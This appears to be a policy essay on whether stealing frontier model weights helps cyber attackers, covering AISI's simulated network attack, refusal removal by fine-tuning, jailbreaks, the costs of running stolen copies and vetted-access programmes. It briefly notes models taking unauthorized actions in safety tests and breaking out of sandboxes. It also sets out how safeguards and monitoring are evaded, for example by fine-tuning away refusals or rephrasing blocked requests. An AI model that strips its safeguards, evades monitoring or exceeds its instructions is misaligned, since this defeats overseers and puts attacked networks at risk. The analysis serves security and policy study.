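| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the results are still fairly informative. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%, the probability of 12 successes in 12 independent runs would be less than about 5% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

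The costs fit Nevo's point that using a model is cheap compared with making one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about 0.23 cents per 1,000 tokens. A thief would probably pay more, because a developer spreads the cost of its servers over many customers. But even at ten times the price, an attack like this would cost under $2,000.

A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended, because a model could make its connections look as if they came from inside the company. It could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. In effect, the models started inside the network, though without a password. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

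The test was also easier than a real attack in other ways. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the patches released from September 2026 onwards. The missing patches matter for the argument about defender access, because an up-to-date network might have held out longer if the models relied on flaws that those patches repair.

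Other features of the test may make the models look weaker than they are. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, and it thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

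AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so in that respect they resembled a stolen copy with its refusals removed. AISI said that important barriers remain between such a test and a real attack, because frontier models have safeguards and monitoring, and an attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid or outpace any team defending it. Mathur says these barriers may not meaningfully stop an attack, but he cites no test of them.

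Stealing the weights removes the developer's safeguards and monitoring from AISI's list but leaves the victim's defences in place. A thief would still have to get into the network and deal with anyone monitoring it, and Haigh stressed that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Zero Energy is therefore most relevant to organizations that have good software protection but nobody on duty at night. A thief attacking one of them would avoid the developer's safeguards, which may be among the few barriers left.

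A thief gains from missing safeguards only if the model is skilled enough to do the harm. AISI had disabled safeguards for this test and GPT-5.6 Sol still never succeeded, so a stolen copy of Sol would probably have been useless for this attack, though a stolen copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would have been useful.

### Hosted safeguards also fail

This argument depends on the hosted model's safeguards working, and they often fail. The GTG-1002 operators got months-old, commercially available software to do most of an espionage campaign for them. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards on many different requests. An attacker who can get the same help through an ordinary account has less reason to attempt the much harder job of stealing the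 weights.

The usual reply is that a developer can see and correct a failure on its own servers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a related example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. By combining them with an attack on the model itself, CAISI could take over the session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. This attack hijacks someone else's model rather than persuading the attacker's own to misbehave, but the correction works in the same way. OpenAI describes quick exchanges with its outside testers to resolve such flaws. It can repair them for every user at once because the product runs on its servers.

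OpenAI refined GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards after Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's cyber models in a mock power plant. The developer can retrain a refusal or add a classifier, and every customer then gets the new version. These corrections don't reach a stolen copy, so if the thief finds a way around a refusal, it will still work years later.

However, a developer has to notice a failure before it can correct it, and attacks are getting faster. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a 10% chance each day of catching an attacker who has got past the refusals. His chance of remaining undetected after t days is 0.9^t, so a ten-day attack would go undetected about 35% of the time. For an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the figure is about 83%, and for one as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, about 93%. The fastest successful run took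 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Monitoring that works over days is therefore most useful against long campaigns and repeat offenders. Against a short attack, the developer has to block the request or stop the model while it is working. After AI models had taken unauthorized actions during safety tests, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight in an NCSC statement and warned that detection after an incident would not be enough on its own. He was talking about models that exceeded their instructions, but a developer has just as little time when a customer is the attacker.

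An attacker's gain from stealing the weights depends on how much better a stolen copy is than his next best tool, so it also depends on how weak the hosted model's safeguards are. If he can reliably jailbreak the hosted model, it may be almost as useful to him as a stolen copy, apart from the risk of being noticed and cut off. As developers improve their safeguards, the hosted model becomes less useful to him and the weights become more worth stealing. Good safeguards on the hosted model are therefore no reason to relax weight security.

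An attacker could also steal a vetted defender's account. An account with access to Daybreak Red would give the attacker a model that completes 95% of advanced requests, without needing the weights or the hardware to run them. Stealing an account is probably much easier than stealing the weights, even though OpenAI requires individual members to use hardware security keys. But OpenAI could detect the misuse and close the account.

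## A stolen copy can be retrained to write exploits

Someone who steals a model's weights can change the model, whereas someone who takes over a vetted defender's account can only use it as the developer built it. Fine-tuning could make a stolen copy more useful for attacks by removing refusals, so that the model attempts more of what the thief asks, and by adding skill, so that more of those attempts succeed. A thief could almost certainly remove refusals, which takes few resources. Adding skill takes more, and it is less clear how much a thief would gain.

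### Removing refusals

A model gets most of its knowledge of software from the text and code in its early training. The developer later trains it to decline certain requests, which changes when the model uses that knowledge but erases little of it. Someone with the weights can therefore train the refusals away without teaching the model anything about hacking.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes early experiments by Qi and colleagues on Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model. Ten training examples were enough to undermine the safety training, and this cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Developers have since looked for ways to make open-weight models resist tampering. According to Gomes, AISI found in 2025 that these methods were still inadequate and that a few dozen examples could remove the safeguards within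 minutes. Users could still strip the safeguards from published weights in 2026, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models and a hosted model that is now very old, but OpenAI's products suggest that refusals are no harder to remove from the newest closed models. OpenAI designed the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals, and by August its successor was completing nearly all the advanced requests that the general model declined. OpenAI also had a harder task than a thief would, because it wanted to remove only the refusals that obstructed defenders, while a thief can try to remove them all.

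### Adding skill

A developer can make a model better at writing exploits by having it practise. The model gets a program with a known flaw and tries to write an exploit, and an automatic check shows whether the exploit works. Training then makes the steps that led to success more likely. This takes a large supply of tasks, reliable checks and enough computing power for the model to fail many times.

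OpenAI's specialised cyber models provide the closest public measure of how much such training adds, because OpenAI built each one from a general model that it also tested. The GPT-5.5 scores below come from OpenAI's June announcement. OpenAI published the ExploitGym scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra when it launched Astra, and Help Net Security reported the ExploitGym scores for the two newer cyber models in November. The web test scores come from ETV Bharat.

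| Test | General model | Specialised model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproduce known flaws) | GPT-5.5: 81.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | 3.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro (find flaws in complex software and prove them) | GPT-5.5: 63.1% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% | 6.7 |
| ExploitGym, June (turn known flaws into working exploits) | GPT-5.5: 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | 13.6 |
| ExploitGym, later scores | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 32.1% | 1.8 |
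| ExploitGym, later scores | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 6.1 |
| Web penetration test (share of flaws found without the source code) | GPT-6 Astra: 32% | GPT-6 Cyber: 40.3% | 8.3 |

The specialised model did better in every row, but the June ExploitGym scores can't be compared with the later ones. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, yet its score of 32.1% is below the 39.5% that GPT-5.5-Cyber got in June. OpenAI had moved to a new version of the test by August, which probably explains the lower score. The later scores for general and specialised models also come from separate announcements, so a gap of 1.8 points may mean nothing.

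Some of each gain may also come from fewer refusals. OpenAI ran Sol and Astra without their production safeguards, but that wouldn't remove refusals trained into the weights. A general model that declines a task presumably scores the same as one that tries and fails. This makes the June gain of 13.6 points especially hard to interpret. The June announcement doesn't include scores for the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less. Those scores would have helped to separate the effect of greater skill from that of fewer refusals.

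The best evidence that training added skill comes from GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI, it beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra did not refuse. If that is right, the training did add skill, but OpenAI made the claim while introducing the product.

GPT-5.6-Cyber had more mixed results. It did better than Sol at finding new flaws in open-source software and judging how serious they were. It did worse on a test that combined finding flaws with writing reports about them. OpenAI thinks this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed, which wouldn't matter to a thief. ExploitBench is more relevant to a thief because it tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a full exploit with more of the browser's protections left on. Sol did best on that test when each model had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber also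 tended to use more tokens, which would matter to a thief with little hardware.

A newer general model seems to add more skill than specialised training does. Astra scored 12.1 points higher than Sol on ExploitGym, about twice the gain from Astra to GPT-6 Cyber. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI acknowledged that the training data might have included some of the older flaws, so it also tested Astra on newer ones.

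The outside company Irregular found a similar jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for Sol. On longer, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Astra still solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

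This jump between generations also explains part of the gap in OpenAI's comparison, in which GPT-6 Cyber wrote exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws and Sol for 166. GPT-6 Cyber had specialised training, but it also started from a better general model.

OpenAI's training mostly removed refusals and added a smaller amount of skill. Astra scored zero on RemoteExploitBench, whose targets include GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, because it refused the tasks. The gap was far smaller on tests that both models attempted. Astra's score was 87% of GPT-6 Cyber's on ExploitGym and 79% of it on the web test. A thief who stole Astra and only removed its refusals would therefore have most of GPT-6 Cyber's skill.

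The remaining gap could still matter in a complicated attack. Suppose an attack needs three exploits, each with an independent chance of success equal to the ExploitGym rate. Astra would succeed in about 7.6% of attacks (0.424³) and GPT-6 Cyber in about 11.4% (0.485³). GPT-6 Cyber's relative advantage would grow from 14% on each exploit to 50% on the whole attack. Retries would narrow the gap. With four independent attempts at a single exploit, Astra would succeed 89% of the time and GPT-6 Cyber 93%. Retries would help less in practice, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason.

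AISI's Zero Energy test suggests that a thief may not need to give a stolen model specialised training. The two models that succeeded, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, are general-purpose.

### Could a thief train the model as well as OpenAI?

A thief would probably improve the model's skills less than OpenAI did. OpenAI has engineers who know the model, isolated environments where it can attack software safely, and security firms that report where it fails. SpecterOps, for example, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. A thief would have to supply much of this himself, and poor training can make a model worse.

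But a thief could draw thousands of practice tasks from published vulnerabilities and old versions of software, and a program can check many of the results automatically. The stolen model could also help write the practice environments. Help Net Security reported that the models in the Zero Energy test built some of their own tools.

A thief could also train the model for things a developer has good reason to avoid, such as ransomware or evading detection. OpenAI, by contrast, works to keep its cyber models within the limits a user sets. The thief may gain most from training for evasion. In Irregular's evasion tests, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, although Astra was better at almost everything else. Deliberate training might improve evasion where general progress did not, or the task may be hard to learn.

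Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested what deliberate misuse of this kind could achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how they trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Even then, it did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below High in both fields.

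This result reassured OpenAI about gpt-oss, but it is less informative about theft. Wallace and colleagues started with a model weaker than the frontier, and expert training did not close the gap. A thief would steal a frontier model to avoid that gap. The study therefore supports the view that the general model matters more than the training added to it.

Lower-skilled criminals already want models of their own. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) cites Xanthorox AI, a model built for attacks and for use on private machines, which appeared on dark-web forums in early 2025. He also points out that adapting a model takes far fewer resources than training it. So there are probably customers for a stolen frontier model with its refusals removed, even if the thief can't improve it.

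### What it takes to run a copy

To run a stolen model at a reasonable speed, a thief needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Developers seldom disclose the size of their strongest closed models, so suppose that one has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 1.05 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough for the weights, but it leaves only 78 gigabytes for everything the model needs to keep track of the tasks it is working on.

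The thief could store each weight in half a byte, which would let the model fit on four chips but might make it less accurate. At two bytes per weight, he would need two full servers. The hardware he actually needs could be several times more or less than this, depending on the model's size.

A criminal group could afford one server. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would cost about $370 if the server did nothing else. That is roughly twice what the same run cost AISI, but far less than a ransomware gang can demand from one victim.

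Finding a server may be harder than paying for it. A cloud company can ask who its customer is, and a thief who puts stolen weights on someone else's machine risks losing them or being caught. But Gomes cites a count of 30 countries where public cloud regions offer suitable chips, so a group could look for a provider that does little to check its customers. The group could also buy its own chips.

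Hardware would be no real obstacle for a large state. Gomes cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Even a state under export controls may be able to smuggle chips in. According to Gomes, the US Department of Justice broke up a network in December 2025 that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be about 4,000 chips. That many H200s could run 500 copies of the invented model. The same number of H100s could run 250, because H100s typically have 80 gigabytes of memory and each copy would need two servers.

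Attacking many networks at once takes far more hardware than attacking one. Suppose each attack lasts 15.4 hours and uses 10 gigabytes of the server's spare memory, so that seven can run at once. One server could then finish about 11 attacks a day, and attacking 1,000 networks in a day would take 92 servers, or 736 chips. The true number may be higher, because running seven attacks together would probably slow each one down. De Gregorio notes that a developer's rate limits don't apply to someone who runs the model himself, but the thief is still limited by his own hardware. A criminal group with one server could attack a steady series of chosen victims, while a state could attack thousands at once.

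Retraining can need more hardware than running the model. A common way of retraining every weight takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16.8 terabytes for the invented model, which is the memory of 120 H200s. Methods that leave most of the weights unchanged need much less, so a group with a server or two could probably remove the refusals. Adding skill through practice is more expensive because it takes so many attempts. At $10 per attempt, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 practice tasks would cost $1 million. A state could easily pay that, but most criminal groups would have little reason to when the model is already skilled.

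These costs should fall, though more slowly than the price of AI in general. Gomes cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Much of that drop came from smaller models that could do the same work, which doesn't make a large stolen model cheaper to run. The thief does benefit from falling hardware prices, which drop about 30% a year according to the same source. At that rate, his costs would fall to about a third after three years. He could save more by training a smaller model on the stolen model's answers, but the smaller model would probably lose some of the skill.

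### Hosted models can be fine-tuned too

Gomes objects that fine-tuning is a poor reason to restrict access to weights, because customers can fine-tune many hosted models too. Experiments by Qi and colleagues support him, since they undermined GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's own service, without access to the model's weights. Gomes concludes that restricting weights leaves "the most vulnerable technical core of the problem intact". He is writing about whether developers should publish weights, but his objection applies equally to theft. A thief would gain little from being able to remove a model's refusals if a paying customer could do it for 20 cents.

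The objection holds only for models that the developer lets customers fine-tune. Gomes says most commercial offerings include fine-tuning, but OpenAI doesn't support it for vetted customers of its cyber model. A developer can offer fine-tuning on its weaker models and withhold it on the ones that can write serious exploits, but it can't stop a thief from fine-tuning a stolen copy.

Even where a customer can fine-tune a hosted model, the developer keeps most of its control. It can inspect the training examples, test the new version before anyone uses it, and limit how much training a customer may do. The new version also runs on the developer's servers, where classifiers can block requests and staff can close the account. The checks on training may fail, particularly if an attacker disguises harmful examples as ordinary ones. Even then, the attacker has removed only the model's refusals, whereas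 someone who steals the weights also escapes the other safeguards and can retrain the model as often as they like.

Gomes is right that guarding the weights would achieve little if the developer also let any customer retrain its strongest cyber model without checking the result. This is a good reason to control hosted fine-tuning, but it doesn't justify leaving the weights easier to steal.

Gomes proposes building controls into the chips. These could log training runs or limit any work that the user has not verified, and might eventually make a stolen copy harder to retrain or run. He acknowledges that older hardware is a problem during the transition, and a thief could keep using chips without the controls for years.

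## Theft ends the lead given to vetted defenders

While a developer controls every copy of a model, it can decide who gets the model's cyber skills first, on what terms and for how long. It can begin with the firms whose software most people rely on, let others in as its safeguards improve, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. After a theft, the developer can still set terms for its own customers, but defenders lose their head start with that model because the thief has the same skills without restrictions and nobody can take them back.

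How much a theft hurts defenders depends on how much work they have left. They would lose almost the whole head start if the weights were stolen in the first week, but very little if they had already fixed every vulnerability the model can find.

### How Anthropic rationed Mythos

Project Glasswing is the clearest case because Anthropic said openly that it was trying to gain time. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic described giving defenders "a head start", and in August it called this a "window of time".

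The program began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

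In the June announcement, Anthropic also said it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Counted from the April launch, the head start might therefore last about 8 to 14 months.

Anthropic then looked for ways to share the model's benefits without giving out its full cyber skills. A week after the June expansion, it released Claude Fable 5, which South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) describes as its most powerful model yet for wider use. Fable 5 had the abilities of a Mythos model, but its safeguards blocked cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. In August, Anthropic turned to products that return only findings or patches. It ran Mythos 5 in its own code scanner and began working with security companies to build the model into tools that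 hospitals and utilities already use.

By October, when Glasswing members moved into the top tier of the merged program, that tier had detailed security conditions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what an organization in the tier must attest to, including phishing-resistant logins, API keys replaced at least every seven days, managed devices with malware protection, controls on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Each organization may approve at most 25 users. If an organization on Anthropic's own platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The conditions rest partly on trust, since members attest to their own controls.

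### The suspension of June 2026

The US government soon showed how quickly hosted access can end. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

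The reasons for the order are known mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no specifics, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company complied with the order but disagreed with it.

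About two weeks later, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that Anthropic was restoring Mythos for select organizations. By October, Anthropic again described a Fable model, Fable 5.1, as available to everyone.

The episode supports the claim that a developer can withdraw a hosted model, even from a very large number of users at once, but relying on that power carries a risk. If someone had stolen the weights of Mythos 5 before 12 June, the order would have cut off the defenders while the thief could still run the model, giving the attacker the lead for about two weeks.

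### A leaked account compared with leaked weights

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, though apparently not to its weights. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord channel, who gather information about unreleased AI models, had been using the model regularly. According to Tech Brew (2026), they told Bloomberg that they first got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing.

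The group got part of what it needed from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. It then guessed where the model was, drawing on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, it also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. Bloomberg had better evidence that the group could use the model, because it saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* says this is apparently how Bloomberg checked the story. The group's account of how long it had had access,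 and the report that it had launched no cyberattacks, are harder to check. In May, The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*, an article drafted with generative AI, still described the investigation as under way.

Much of this breach was reversible. Anthropic could cancel the contractor's credentials, move the model, and check any logs for what the group had asked. If the answers revealed software flaws, it could warn the software's makers. The group would keep any exploits it had already saved, but Anthropic could stop it from getting more. A thief who had copied the weights could have kept using the model after the credentials were cancelled.

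However, the group reportedly still had access when the story came out, two weeks after the launch. State hackers would have had less reason to show a journalist what they had done.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. He also said, less convincingly, that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. He gave no evidence for this, and a leaked login does not indicate that a state has the weights.

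The risk of a leak grows quickly as members are added. As a rough calculation, suppose each member organization has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a given month is then about 5% with 50 members and about 18% with 200, and a leak is almost certain with 10,000 (1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995). The risk of weight theft does not grow in the same way, because new members get accounts rather than copies of the weights. Wider access therefore mostly adds breaches that a developer can reverse.

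### Can access be wide and the head start last?

The argument that a thief would gain little assumes that many defenders have access, because they must search and repair most of the software that matters. But a head start also requires keeping attackers out, which is easiest with few members. In June, Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing therefore included roughly one in a thousand of those likely to need access, though its members looked after unusually important software.

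A developer can't easily claim both that defenders still need a head start and that theft would gain an attacker almost nothing. If defenders still need the head start, many flaws must remain unrepaired, and a thief could attack them. On 8 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". By the company's own account, then, defenders still needed the time that a theft would have taken from them.

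A hypothetical example separates the effect of wide access from the effect of time. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws that only the frontier model can find, and that attackers will get an equally good model after 12 months even without a theft. Defenders repair 20 of these flaws a month with narrow access and 60 with wide access, and they continue the repairs after a theft. One measure of the theft's harm is the flaw-month, which is one month in which one flaw stays open to the thief when he could not yet have found it without the theft.

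| Time of theft | Cost with narrow access | Cost with wide access |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10,560 flaw-months | 7,680 flaw-months |
| After 6 months | 4,920 | 2,760 |
| After 12 months | 0 | 0 |

Wide access reduces the damage from a theft at launch by 27%, and from a theft after six months by 44%. Delaying the theft by six months helps more than widening access. Even with narrow access, the delay cuts the damage by more than half, mainly because the thief gains less time. Securing the weights therefore matters most when a model is new, which is also when defender access has provided the least protection.

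When access is narrow, as it was in April, a thief would gain nearly everything the model can do. Most organizations had never used it then, and even the partners had barely begun their repairs. The partners' patches would give people outside the program some protection, but only for software the partners make.

Wide vetted access lets defenders repair more, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal or obtain by fraud. Anthropic tested how useful each kind of account is by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a set of cyber operations with several stages. Help Net Security reported the results for the accounts, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported the rate without safeguards.

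| Access to Opus 5.5 | Attempts that met a block | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0% |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 8% |
| Red Team Access | None | 68% |
| No safeguards | – | 67.6% |

For an attacker with an ordinary account, stealing the weights would raise the success rate on this test from zero to about two thirds. An attacker who had got into a Red Team account would have no more success with stolen weights, but might still steal them to avoid monitoring, retrain the model and keep it after Anthropic closed the account. The test is small and Anthropic's own, and a patient attacker would rephrase a blocked request, so the zero for ordinary accounts probably overstates how well the safeguards work.

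This result makes the Red Team tier a weak point in the defenders' head start. An organization in that tier may approve up to 75 users, and an attacker could get in through any one of them. The tier below it is larger but much less useful for attacks.

Developers can ease the conflict by sharing a model's results more widely than access to the model itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare use OpenAI's cyber models on behalf of their customers. Only these partners have access to the models, so thousands of companies could repair flaws while far fewer people can direct the models. Some findings could still reach attackers, because a customer who scans his own code may learn of a flaw in a library that others also use.

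A model's weights can still be worth stealing after a developer releases the model to the public with its cyber skills blocked. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to the public in November, shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2 but has different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers block a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A thief who stole the weights behind Fable would therefore have the weights behind Mythos, without the classifiers.

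So vetted defenders can keep their head start after a general release, as long as the blocks keep attackers from using the public product's full cyber skills. Stealing the weights would end that head start, just as it would have in April. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that its safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are right, the blocks interrupt ordinary programmers less often, and a thief would have the same advantage over a public user as before.

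After a theft, the developer can give defenders a new lead with a better model. A thief who took Mythos Preview in April would not have had Mythos 5.2 in November. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, but that Mythos 5.2 had still roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 achieved in its scanning campaign. Anthropic published his comment with the launch, so it is hardly neutral. Still, it suggests that an old stolen copy would miss flaws that defenders can now repair, and that a stolen copy of the newer model could find flaws that months of earlier scanning had missed, even in well-tested software.

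Each large improvement thus creates a new head start for the developer to protect. Guarding one model well has little lasting benefit if the developer guards the next one badly.

### Should a private company choose who gets defended?

Some people may doubt this head start is worth protecting, because Anthropic decides who gets it. Its first partners were mostly large American technology firms. Tech Brew noted that the Discord group reportedly had access to Mythos before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's networks. Lindner warned that AI attacks could hit smaller companies hardest, and those companies were the least likely to be early partners. A company that sells access also has a commercial interest in making its model sound too dangerous for ordinary customers. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based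 marketing", though as a competitor he had an interest in saying so.

The objection has force because a hospital outside the program has no say in Anthropic's priorities and no right to join. Government involvement only partly answers it. Anthropic reviews applicants for its top tier together with the US government, which may reassure Americans more than it reassures a power company in another country. The June order called for excluding all foreign nationals, including those defending systems that Americans also use.

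But these are reasons to let someone else decide who gets access, which is possible only while access can still be controlled. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from governments and companies, might eventually run such projects. In its June statement it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. Either kind of authority could move hosted access from one group to another within days, but neither could do anything about a stolen copy.

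A theft would usually not help the organizations Anthropic left out either, because a spy agency or a criminal gang would keep the model for itself. If the thief published the weights, small firms and foreign hospitals with the necessary hardware could use them, but every attacker could use them too, before the new users had repaired anything. The organizations without access would probably suffer most from a secret theft, because attackers would have the model and they still would not.

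## The argument that attackers will get the capability without theft

Attackers may soon have little need to steal a frontier model. They can download an open-weight model, and the best of these trail the best closed models by months. A rival developer can also copy some of a closed model's skill by training its own model on the closed model's answers. If attackers will have the capability within months anyway, a developer who guards its weights heavily gains only a short delay. On this view, it would do more good by getting better tools to defenders sooner.

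Defender access makes theft less valuable by leaving fewer flaws for the thief to attack. Theft also becomes less valuable when attackers' best alternative to stolen weights improves, but that makes everyone less safe. Supporters of this argument can fairly reply that this is a reason to give defenders access first.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, comes close to this position. CNAS (2026) notes that US companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights and that copying a model through its answers "circumvents these defenses". But CNAS treats this copying as a second vulnerability to fix, which is no reason to leave the weights unprotected.

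Some attackers already have capable AI agents. In July the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

### How far behind open-weight models are

In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at long autonomous tasks, at roughly half the running cost. AISI tested its hacking skills specifically and found it further behind the leading models.

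AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For each, AISI looked for closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Their difficulty ranged from the level of someone with technical training but little knowledge of security to that of an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the tasks were at expert level, so the test gives limited information about the hardest work.

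The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, but V4-Pro was further behind on this test.

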